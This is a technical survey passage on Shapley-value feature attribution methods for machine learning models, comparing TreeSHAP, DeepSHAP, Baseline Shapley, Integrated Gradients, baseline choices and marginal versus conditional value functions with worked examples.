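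The method has to include triples to do better. In tests on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, the version with triples had the lowest error on several of the smaller games. The gains were modest with 60 or more features, where only a few triples could be included. With 101 features there are 166,650 possible triples, but the tests allowed at most 20,000 coalitions.

Sampling error matters most when features have similar Shapley values, because it can change their ranking. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting whether the estimates have converged, along with the definition of v and the data used to compute it. They also warn that the common rule of stopping once the largest standard error falls below a threshold can end sampling before the ranking is stable.

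### Algorithms for trees and neural networks

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. A leaf's contribution to the output depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so its game involves only those features. Suppose a leaf returns 1 when x2 and x3 both exceed 0.5. If the explained input meets both conditions and the baseline meets neither, the leaf returns 1 only when both features are present, so each gets 1/2. Because Shapley values are linear, the algorithm can add up the results for all leaves and trees.

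One version of TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for a baseline or a marginal expectation, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of comparison inputs. The path-dependent version weights each branch by the number of training records that reach it, as Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence does. It doesn't process each comparison input, but it only approximates the conditional expectation. The two versions can therefore explain the same prediction differently, even though neither has sampling error.

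For neural networks, DeepSHAP applies approximate Shapley rules at each layer and passes the credit backwards to the inputs. This is fast, but it doesn't generally give the Shapley values of the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. If the network computes x1x2 first and then multiplies by x3, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x3 and splits the other half between x1 and x2, which results in (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the network computes x2x3 first, the result is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

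Both calculations implement the same function, and symmetry requires 1/3 for each feature. An attribution from DeepSHAP can therefore depend on how a network arranges its arithmetic. The example proves that the error can occur but doesn't show how large it is in trained networks. Chen and colleagues also classify DeepSHAP as biased, but they cite evidence that its explanations are useful in practice.

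### Other division rules

In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that the Shapley axioms give little reason to prefer the Shapley value for explaining models. They think efficiency is the property that matters, because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study. They consider choosing v more important than choosing the division rule, since no rule can correct a badly chosen v.

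But efficiency alone is a weak requirement, because dividing the output equally among all features satisfies it even if the model ignores most of them. The two families of rules that Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend avoid this because they also satisfy the dummy property. The table applies the Shapley value and some alternatives to two functions at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0.

| Rule | x1 + x2x3 | x1x2x3 | Property it gives up |
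|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | None of the four |
| Fixed order x1, x2, x3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Symmetry |
| Dividends shared in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1 | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Symmetry |
| Banzhaf value | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Efficiency |

The Weber set contains every rule that averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival, with any probabilities for the orders. The Shapley value makes all orders equally likely, which is a natural default when there is no reason to favour any of them. Asymmetric Shapley values instead use causal knowledge and allow only orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If v is a conditional expectation, a cause then gets credit for the information it carries about its effects. But if absent features are set to 0, this restriction can reduce the cause's credit. In x1 + x2x3, if x2 causes x3, x2 always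 arrives before x3, when the product is still 0, and so gets no credit. The method also requires a causal graph, which analysts seldom have.

The Owen value also restricts the orders, keeping related features together by allowing only orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. With x1 and x2 as a group, it divides x1x2x3 into (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the same division DeepSHAP gave in the example. This division is defensible if the analyst grouped the two features because they belong together, as two measurements of blood pressure do, but in DeepSHAP the network's layout determines the grouping.

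The Harsanyi set contains every rule that divides each dividend among the members of its coalition in fixed, non-negative shares. It includes the whole Weber set, since any order of arrival gives a dividend to the last member of the coalition to arrive. It also includes rules that no set of orders can reproduce, such as one that gives the dividend of {x1, x2} to x1, that of {x2, x3} to x2 and that of {x1, x3} to x3. The drawback of this flexibility is that the analyst has to justify the shares for every coalition with a nonzero dividend. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest deriving shares from an optimization problem but say that nobody has explored this yet.

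Their main example of a successful alternative is proportional marginal effects, the method that gave an unused feature none of the variance in the earlier two-feature case. This method is not linear, because the proportions depend on v itself. It is also harder to apply to single predictions, because a feature can lower a prediction, whereas explained variance is never negative. If one feature alone adds 1 and another alone subtracts 1, there is no sensible way to divide the prediction in proportion to their contributions.

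The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition that a feature can join, as if a coin flip decided whether each other feature was present. It equals the average of v over all coalitions with the feature minus the average over all coalitions without it. Every sampled coalition therefore helps estimate the value of every feature, whereas each evaluation in permutation sampling contributes to at most two. But the values needn't add up to the output. For a product of ten features at an input of all ones, they add up to about 2% of the output. Rescaling them to the right total restores efficiency but loses linearity.

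## Comparing with one baseline input: Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients

The simplest choice of v(S) is the output of f when the features in S take their values from the explained input x and the rest take theirs from a single baseline b. The Shapley value of this game is called Baseline Shapley. The examples in the previous section used it, mostly with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients also compares x with a baseline, but it moves all the features from b to x together instead of switching them one at a time. Both methods divide f(x) − f(b) among the features.

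### Two routes from the baseline to the input

With two features there are only two orders of arrival, so Baseline Shapley gives x1 the value

φ1 = ½[f(x1, b2) − f(b1, b2)] + ½[f(x1, x2) − f(b1, x2)].

Integrated Gradients accumulates the derivative along the straight line from b to x:

IGj = (xj − bj) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj (b + t(x − b)) dt.

In practice, software approximates the integral.

1. The analyst chooses b and a number of steps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the usual recommendation as 20 to 300.
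2. The software computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line.
3. It averages each feature's derivatives and multiplies the average by xj − bj.

The exact attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), so if the computed sum is far from this difference, the analyst should use more steps.

With two features, the baseline b and the input x are opposite corners of a rectangle. Baseline Shapley averages each feature's contribution over the two routes from b to x along the edges, while Integrated Gradients adds up each feature's contribution along the diagonal. With d features there are d! edge routes, but Integrated Gradients still follows one diagonal and needs the same number of gradients regardless of d, so it suits images with thousands of pixels.

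A decision tree's derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients would give every feature zero even when the outputs at b and x differ. This is the main reason *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) recommends Baseline Shapley for tabular data.

### One prediction, six baselines

For the product model, both methods give x1 the value (x1 − b1)(x2 + b2)/2, and the formula for x2 is the same with the features swapped. The table shows the values for the same output, f(1, 1) = 1, with six different baselines.

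| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Total to divide | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −3) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline affects both the size and the sign of the attributions. With the baseline (2, 2), both features get −1.5 because their values and the output are lower than at the baseline. With (0, 2), the total is 1, as it was with (0, 0), but x1's attribution is three times as large and x2's is negative.

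A feature's attribution also depends on the other feature's baseline value. With the baseline (0, −3), x1 rises from 0 to 1 but gets −1, because raising x1 lowers the output while x2 is negative. At (1, 1) the derivative with respect to x1 is positive, so it would be wrong to read the −1 as "more x1 would lower the output". The last row is perhaps the most misleading, because both features get 0 even though each moved by 2. The outputs at the baseline and the input happen to be equal, and each feature's positive and negative effects cancel.

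### Two ways to share a cost

Economists had studied both methods as rules for sharing a joint cost. Suppose that several towns order water from one supplier, that xj is town j's order, and that f(x) is the cost of delivering all the orders. The baseline is zero orders, and the cost never falls when an order grows. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that Shapley's axioms could be reinterpreted. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, describes the Shapley–Shubik method as applying the Shapley formula to stand-alone costs, where a group's stand-alone cost is the cost of serving those towns without the others. This is Baseline Shapley. In 1974, Aumann and Shapley proposed a different method, which treats every unit ordered as a separate player. Integrated Gradients is their method applied to a model.

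Let the cost be (x1 + x2)³, with orders of 5 and 1, so that the total is 216. Under Shapley–Shubik, the large town adds 125 if it arrives first and 215 if it arrives second, which averages 170. The small town adds 1 or 91, which averages 46. The large town therefore pays 34 per unit and the small one 46. Under Aumann–Shapley, the six units are interchangeable and each costs 36, so the towns pay 180 and 36. Integrated Gradients gives the same two numbers. (For functions that don't depend only on the total, one has to divide the orders into ever smaller units before the two calculations agree.)

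The second division is based on proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi find the Integrated Gradients result a bit more principled in this example. Proportionality is useful for models because, combined with scale invariance (described below), it implies that the output of any function of a weighted sum must be divided in proportion to βj(xj − bj). Logistic regression is such a function, so Integrated Gradients divides a change in predicted probability in the same ratio as the change in log-odds, while Baseline Shapley generally doesn't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) acknowledge in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that proportionality at first looks more sensible for costs than for models, since it makes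 little sense to add a person's age to their income.

Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, but Integrated Gradients does not. This property requires that, if f never decreases in feature j, raising feature j alone must not lower its attribution. Take f = min(x1, x2) with a baseline of zeros. At (0.9, 1), x1 is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 0.9 to x1. At (1.1, 1), x2 is the smaller value along the line, so x1's attribution is zero. An applicant could thus raise their income and get a higher score, yet income's attribution would fall. Baseline Shapley attributes 0.45 to x1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

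Both methods satisfy scale invariance, meaning that changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't affect the attributions if the analyst also converts the baseline. Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* considers cost-sharing methods that are additive and satisfy the dummy property. Among these, the only methods that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity are averages over orders of arrival, of which Shapley–Shubik is the symmetric one. Aumann–Shapley is the only one that satisfies both scale invariance and proportionality. No method in this class can therefore have all three properties, and choosing between the two methods means giving up either demand monotonicity or proportionality.

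### A misprint, and how often the methods differ

Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on min(x1, x2) at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1), because x2 is the smaller value everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input except at the start. For Baseline Shapley, they report 2.5 for x1 and −1.5 for x2. These values correctly add up to 1, the change in output, but they don't follow from the paper's definition. The output stays at 0 until both features have been changed from the baseline to their input values, so whichever is changed second adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. Neither value can be negative, since raising a feature never lowers the minimum.

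The correction matters because Sundararajan and Najmi interpret the misprinted values to mean that x1 pushes the minimum up and x2 pushes it down. With the correct values, Baseline Shapley gives equal credit to the two features, since both are necessary for a nonzero output, while Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the one that limits the output.

At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients is undefined for this function, because the minimum has no derivative at any point where x1 = x2. The attribution switches from one feature to the other when the input crosses that line. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that, in networks with ReLU or max operations, there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change relative to the input. If the model's gradient changes at a limited rate, the attributions do too.

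Feng and colleagues show that Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for sums of one-feature functions, for products in which every feature appears once, and for sums of these two kinds of function. Squaring one feature in a product can make the attributions differ. For x1x2² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each feature, while Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2.

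Feng and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated records from each of two known functions and compared the methods at 100 inputs. They judged the differences "not excessively big" but described the simulations as limited. Both functions had at most eight features.

### Repairs to the uniqueness proofs

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, made two claims to justify the method. The first was that only path methods, which accumulate derivatives along a path from b to x, satisfy efficiency, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires the attributions to depend on the function f and not on how a network computes it. The second claim was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features equally.

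Lundstrom and colleagues found that the first part relies on a cost-sharing theorem that doesn't carry over to models. In cost sharing, f never decreases and nobody pays a negative share. But a model's output can fall when a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this permits methods that the theorem was supposed to exclude.

Their counterexample uses the product model with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The output rises by 1 while x1 changes and falls by 1 while x2 returns to 0, so x1 gets an attribution of 1 and x2 gets −1. The method satisfies all four axioms, but x2 gets −1 even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

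They repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if f never decreases as features move from their baseline values towards their values in x. For smooth models, a method that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, linearity and the dummy property must be an average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both fit this description, so the repaired theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

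The second part also had a gap. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that other single paths treat interchangeable features equally too. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same value in x, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by adding scale invariance, which requires the path to have the same shape for every pair of baseline and input.

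Sundararajan and Najmi's proofs for both methods had the same problem with negative values. They argued that any attribution satisfying linearity and scale invariance is the difference between two cost-sharing solutions. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that, for a single feature, the attribution f(b) − f(x) satisfies both axioms but always has the wrong sign. The non-decreasing positivity axiom rules it out. The published uniqueness statements also omit efficiency, although the cost-sharing theorem quoted for Baseline Shapley includes it. Uniqueness fails without efficiency, because giving every feature zero satisfies all the other axioms listed for either method.

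Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several characterizations of Integrated Gradients, each with a requirement that Baseline Shapley doesn't meet. The examples in the table use a baseline of zeros.

| Requirement | What it demands | What Baseline Shapley does instead |
|---|---|---|
| A single path, with symmetry and scale invariance | All attributions come from one path on which no feature reverses direction | Averages d! paths |
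| Proportionality, with scale invariance | Functions of a sum divide in proportion to the feature values | Gives 170 and 46 for (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) |
| Symmetric monotonicity | A feature whose slope is never greater than another's gets no more credit per unit of change | Gives 34 and 46 per unit for the same function, although the slopes are equal |
| Division by powers, with continuity | x1 to the power a times x2 to the power c divides in the ratio a : c | Gives 1/2 and 1/2 for x1x2² at (1, 1) |

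The first three results apply to ReLU networks, with small changes to the conditions, and the last applies only to smooth functions that a Taylor series can represent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best. They suggest using the distinguishing axioms to decide where Integrated Gradients is appropriate. This seems the right way to use these theorems, but none of the theorems helps with choosing a baseline, which mattered far more than the choice of method in the product model.

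### Zero, mean, blurred and task-specific baselines

Both methods give zero to any feature that has the same value in x and b. In Baseline Shapley, switching such a feature changes nothing, and in Integrated Gradients the factor xj − bj is zero. A zero attribution in this case does not show whether f uses the feature.

With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel in a photograph therefore gets zero attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that may rely on black pixels to recognize a blackbird. A white baseline gives white pixels zero attribution instead.

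In tabular data, the meaning of zero depends on how each feature is coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender as a feature. If men are coded as 0, a zero baseline represents a man, so a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1, the zero baseline represents a woman, and his gender gets −10 for the same prediction. This doesn't contradict scale invariance, because the analyst recoded the input but not the baseline.

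A baseline made of the features' means avoids that problem in a linear model, where Chen and colleagues get the same attributions under either coding. But the mean of a gender variable represents a person who is half male and half female, and a nonlinear model's output for such an input may be unpredictable. Higgs and colleagues similarly warn that the mean state of a physical system may never occur, which they say is common in high dimensions. They used a mean baseline to explain their network's forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, and all three variables appeared to have little importance near the centre of the region that the system visits. States there are close to the baseline, so the small values may reflect the choice of baseline more than the network's behaviour.

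A blurred copy of the image, used as the baseline, keeps the broad colours but removes the detail, so the attributions measure the effect of the detail. An evenly coloured area gets almost no attribution because blurring barely changes it.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested these options for a ResNet18 classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs. It scored them with DiffID, which is based on how the prediction changes as pixels are inserted or deleted in order of attribution. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

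A deletion test has to replace the deleted pixels with something, so it has a baseline of its own, and its results don't establish that blurring is the correct choice. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion achieve the best possible deletion score when the test replaces pixels with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad achieve it when the test uses uniform noise.

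Some researchers choose a baseline that has a meaning in their field. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from recordings of brain activity, used one baseline of zeros, which represents no signal, and one of random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The noise is statistically more like a recording but lacks its patterns over time. Attributions from the zero baseline therefore include the effect of there being any signal, while those from the noise baseline come closer to measuring what the patterns contribute.

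*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that medical models need a healthy counterfactual as the baseline, meaning a version of the same patient's data without the disease. It proves that with a perfect counterfactual, Integrated Gradients gives nonzero values only to features that the disease affects. This result is limited because all the other features equal their baseline values and would get zero whatever the model did with them. The paper also shows that a nearly perfect counterfactual gives nearly the same attributions, but it is difficult to produce one and to know that it is nearly perfect.

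### Mixtures that can't occur

Even if b and x are both realistic, the inputs that the methods construct from them may not be. If the baseline is a pregnant woman and the explained input is a man, Baseline Shapley evaluates f for a pregnant man, and Integrated Gradients evaluates it for people who are partly male and partly pregnant. For images, Baseline Shapley evaluates patchworks of original and baseline pixels. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline evaluates darker copies of the whole image, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider more realistic.

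The straight-line path is an advantage when features are strongly dependent. If two features always record the same measurement, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on inputs that occur, while Baseline Shapley also needs f at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. But like ALE, Integrated Gradients still depends on the values of f just off that line. For the functions x1², x2² and x1x2, it gives the two features attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), although the three functions agree on every real record.

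### The baseline as the user's question

Sundararajan and Najmi defend the need for a baseline because it lets the user fit the explanation to its purpose. For example, a person refused a loan can do something about a missing high school diploma but not about their age. If the baseline has the applicant's own age and differs only in features they can change, those features get all the credit. Higgs and colleagues also count an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes the question clear.

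This is a good reply, and it also explains why the six rows for the product model don't contradict one another. "Why is the output 1 and not 0?" and "Why is it 1 and not 4?" are different questions. Even two baselines with the same output can lead to different questions, because they differ from x in different features.

A feature gets zero attribution whenever its value matches the baseline, which limits what we can conclude from the attributions. In the loan example, age gets zero for this reason, but it may still affect the decision. It can also affect the other attributions. In the product model with baseline (1, 0), x1 gets zero, but x2 gets a credit of 1 only because x1 is 1. A lender could exploit this by choosing a baseline with the applicant's own postcode, so that postcode gets zero even if the model penalizes it heavily. An auditor therefore needs to see the baseline along with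 the attributions, and preferably to choose it.

Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a baseline and keeping it in mind takes effort, and that sometimes no single choice is compelling. Some methods derive a baseline from the model itself. More commonly, methods average the attributions over many baselines, often drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) traces this approach through several earlier papers.

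## Filling in absent features from data: marginal and conditional expectations

An analyst who doesn't want to defend a single baseline can compute Baseline Shapley using many records from the data as baselines and average the results. Chen and colleagues point out that this average equals the Shapley value of one game, in which v(S) is the marginal expectation. This is the mean output when the features in S keep their values from the explained input and the others take theirs from a random record. Mixing values this way can create off-distribution inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The conditional expectation avoids this by using only values that occur together with those of the features in S. The two expectations are equal when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, a feature can matter under one expectation but not the other, and researchers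 disagree about which to use.

### Four ways to define v(S)

Let xS be the explained input's values for the features in S, and let X₋S be the absent features, treated as random.

| Value function | v(S) | What the analyst must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation | E[f(xS, X₋S)], taking all absent values from the same random record | An average over a sample of records |
| Product of marginals | The same average, but drawing each absent feature separately | One distribution per feature |
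| Conditional expectation | E[f(X) \| XS = xS] | The distribution of the absent features given the present ones, for up to 2^d coalitions |
| Retraining | fS(xS), the prediction of a new model trained only on the features in S | Up to 2^d models, from inputs and outcomes |

Statisticians first used retraining to measure feature importance in linear regression. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, with a co-author, applied it to single predictions in 2009. In 2014 they stopped retraining and instead averaged the outputs of one fixed model over random values of the absent features. Quantitative Input Influence, a method by Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), uses the product of marginals to deliberately break correlations between features.

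Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they suggested two simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation equals the marginal expectation, and if the model is also linear, absent features can be replaced by their means. KernelSHAP assumes independence, so it uses the marginal expectation as its value function even though SHAP values are defined with the conditional one. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended KernelSHAP to dependent features by estimating the conditional expectation.

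Sundararajan and Najmi use the product model to show that the marginal expectation and the product of marginals differ. In their example, half the records are (0, 0), the other half are (1, 1), and the input being explained is (1, 1).

| Value function | v(∅) | v({x1}) = v({x2}) | v(both) | Total to divide | Each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
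| Product of marginals | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model's output averages 0.5 over real records. Drawing the features separately produces (1, 1) only a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 0.25 and the total to divide among the features rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Retraining gives the same numbers as the conditional expectation if the outcome equals x1x2 and every model fits perfectly.

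The marginal and conditional attributions are both 0.25 here. With the marginal expectation, the first feature added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5. With the conditional expectation, the first contributes 0.5, because its value determines the other feature's value, and the second contributes nothing.

### A feature that the model ignores

The marginal and conditional attributions differ if the records stay the same but the model is f = x2. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through this case with x1 and x2 swapped. At (1, 1), conditioning on x1 = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, since x2 must then be 1 as well. The conditional attributions are therefore 0.25 for each feature, although f does not depend on x1. The marginal expectation stays at 0.5 when x1 is fixed at 1, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 0.5.

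Computing the marginal expectation, however, requires evaluating f at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Suppose another model agrees with f = x2 everywhere except at (1, 0), where it returns 3. Its predictions for real records are the same, but the marginal attributions change from (0, 0.5) to (0.75, −0.25). The conditional attributions don't change, because they depend only on outputs at inputs that occur.

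Conditional attributions, like Shapley effects, are therefore the same for f = x1, f = x2 and f = ½x1 + ½x2 on these records. The marginal attributions are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), so they show which features each formula contains.

### Setting an input and observing a feature

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal expectations with an argument from causal inference. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The real characteristics may cause one another in unknown ways, but the argument relies only on the fact that the entered numbers cause the output.

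To measure the effect of the inputs in S, we set them to xS and leave the others alone. Changing the postcode on a loan application, for example, doesn't change the income entered on it. The absent inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, and averaging the output over that distribution gives the marginal expectation. Learning where a real applicant lives, however, changes what we expect their income to be. The conditional expectation includes that change, so it mixes the effect of postcode with the effect of income. The same argument counts against the product of marginals, because setting one input doesn't change the dependence among the rest.

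Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP's theory was wrong to use the conditional expectation, and that its approximation, the marginal expectation, is the right choice. They warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, citing the work of Aas and colleagues as an example. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal expectation by default.

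The argument works for someone who wants to know how the function uses its inputs, but it doesn't show that every user wants to know this. It also leaves the problem at (1, 0) unsolved. An intervention on the inputs is well defined there, but the model's response may be an accident of training.

### Credit for information

Aas and colleagues argue that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They support this with simulations in which their method comes closer than KernelSHAP to the true Shapley values. But they use conditional Shapley values as the true ones, so the simulations show that their method estimates those values better and can't show that they are the right values to estimate.

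Marginal and conditional attributions can differ even for a linear model. Let f = x2, where x1 and x2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, the output equals its average of 0. The marginal attributions are both 0. The conditional ones are 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, because the expected value of x2 given x1 = 2 is 1, and the actual value is 0. If x1 measures the wealth of an applicant's neighbourhood and x2 is income, the conditional attributions reflect that the applicant earns less than expected for the neighbourhood. That may interest someone studying the applicants, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know which inputs lowered the model's output.

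This information can be useful in a fairness audit. A lender's model may ignore ethnicity but use postcode, which is a proxy for it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the view that an explanation should reveal this indirect influence. Conditional attributions can do so if the auditor includes ethnicity as a feature, whereas its marginal attribution will always be zero. But a nonzero conditional attribution doesn't establish a proxy problem. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that didn't use body mass index. Body mass index still received a high conditional attribution, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which affect the model's predictions. An auditor can't tell from the attribution alone whether a model uses a feature, a substitute for it or something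 that merely correlates with it.

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for helping a developer find out which inputs the model uses, and conditional values for showing what information its predictions contain.

### Causal relations between the features

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which also uses an intervention, but on the real features, so that changing one feature can change others. In the example with f = x2 and x1 = x2, if x1 causes x2, setting x1 to 1 also makes x2 equal to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. If instead x2 causes x1, or both have a common cause, setting x1 does not change x2, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 0.5. An unused feature therefore gets credit only if it affects a feature that the model uses. The method can also split a feature's credit into a direct part and a part that passes through other features.

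*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues against both standard expectations on causal grounds. If x1 causes x2, the marginal expectation misses x1's indirect effect, because it draws x2 as if x1 had no influence on it. The conditional expectation uses x2 as information about x1, so it gives x2 credit as if x2 influenced x1. The paper's method, DAG-SHAP, attributes the output to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to whole features.

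Like asymmetric Shapley values, these methods require a causal graph, which Chen and colleagues say is unknown in the vast majority of applications. Even when an analyst knows the graph, a causal attribution reflects the world as well as the model. Two banks using the same model could get different attributions for the same applicant if they assumed different causal graphs.

### Axioms that hold for v but not for f

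Sundararajan and Najmi construct a small population in which a feature the model does not use gets half the credit under conditional values. The probability ε is very small, and the input being explained is (5, 5).

| Probability | x1 | x2 | f1 = x2² | f2 = x1 | f1 + f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The output is 25 and the average of f1 is about 2.5, so the two features share the difference of 22.5. Only the rare records have x1 = 5, and they also have x2 = 5, so knowing either value reveals that the output is 25. With the conditional expectation, whichever feature is added first therefore gets the whole 22.5, and each feature gets 11.25 on average. With the marginal expectation, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 22.5.

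Conditional attributions can also violate demand monotonicity. Let f = 100x1 + x2, and let (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) be equally common. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 while x1 = 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution of x2 falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x2 = 0 occurs only with x1 = 1, so x2 = 0 gets credit for part of x1's large contribution. A user who compared the two attributions would think that the model penalizes a high x2. The marginal attribution of x2 correctly rises from −2/3 to 1/3.

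The symmetry example in the section on the Shapley value, where two interchangeable features got 0.9 and 0.4, doesn't help to choose between marginal and conditional expectations, because its features are independent and both expectations give the same values. Janzing and colleagues don't regard the unequal values as a fault, because the attributions explain why the output differs from its average, and a feature further from its own average contributes more to that difference. This is convincing because, in a linear model with independent features, a feature exactly at its average contributes nothing to the difference.

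### A counterexample to linearity that changes the features

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional values violate linearity. They treat f1 as a function of x2 alone and f2 as a function of x1 alone. Then x2 gets 22.5 for f1 and 0 for f2, but 13.25 rather than 22.5 for f1 + f2.

The comparison changes the set of features along with the function. Keeping both features in all three games gives a different result:

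| Function | Total to divide | Both features in every game: x1, x2 | Only the features used: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = x2² | 22.5 | 11.25, 11.25 | –, 22.5 |
| f2 = x1 | 4 | 2, 2 | 4, – |
| f1 + f2 | 26.5 | 13.25, 13.25 | 13.25, 13.25 |

When both features are included throughout, linearity holds, since 11.25 + 2 = 13.25. Linearity always holds for a fixed distribution and set of features, because conditional expectations are additive and the Shapley value is linear in v. The example is therefore another form of the dummy problem, in which adding an unused but informative feature changes the attributions.

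Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity for a model made of two small decision trees. An analyst would get such failures by explaining each tree with only the features it splits on. The analyst can prevent these failures by using the full list of features for both trees before adding their conditional attributions.

### Redundant features

Kumar and colleagues object to conditional values in general because they depend on the choice of features. In their example, a dataset contains a feature and an exact copy of it. We can illustrate this with the product model, where x1 and x2 are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) each feature gets 0.375. If we add x3, an exact copy of x2, the conditional attributions become 0.417 for x1 and 0.167 each for x2 and x3. The copies together get 0.333, less than x2 had alone. With the marginal expectation, adding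 a copy that f doesn't use leaves the first two attributions at 0.375.

If x2 is a protected characteristic and x3 is an unprotected one perfectly correlated with it, two auditors could report different figures for the same model just because only one of them included x3. Adding x3 changes the credit given to x1 because of the interaction. In the model x1 + x2, it would only split x2's credit equally between x2 and x3.

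Asymmetric Shapley values partly solve this problem by adding causes before their effects. If x2 causes x3, then x3 always comes after x2 and gets 0. Contrary to what Kumar and colleagues say, the other shares don't generally return to their original values if all the permitted orders are equally likely. In this example, x1 still gets 0.417 and x2 gets 0.333. They return to the original 0.375 each only if x3 must also come after x1.

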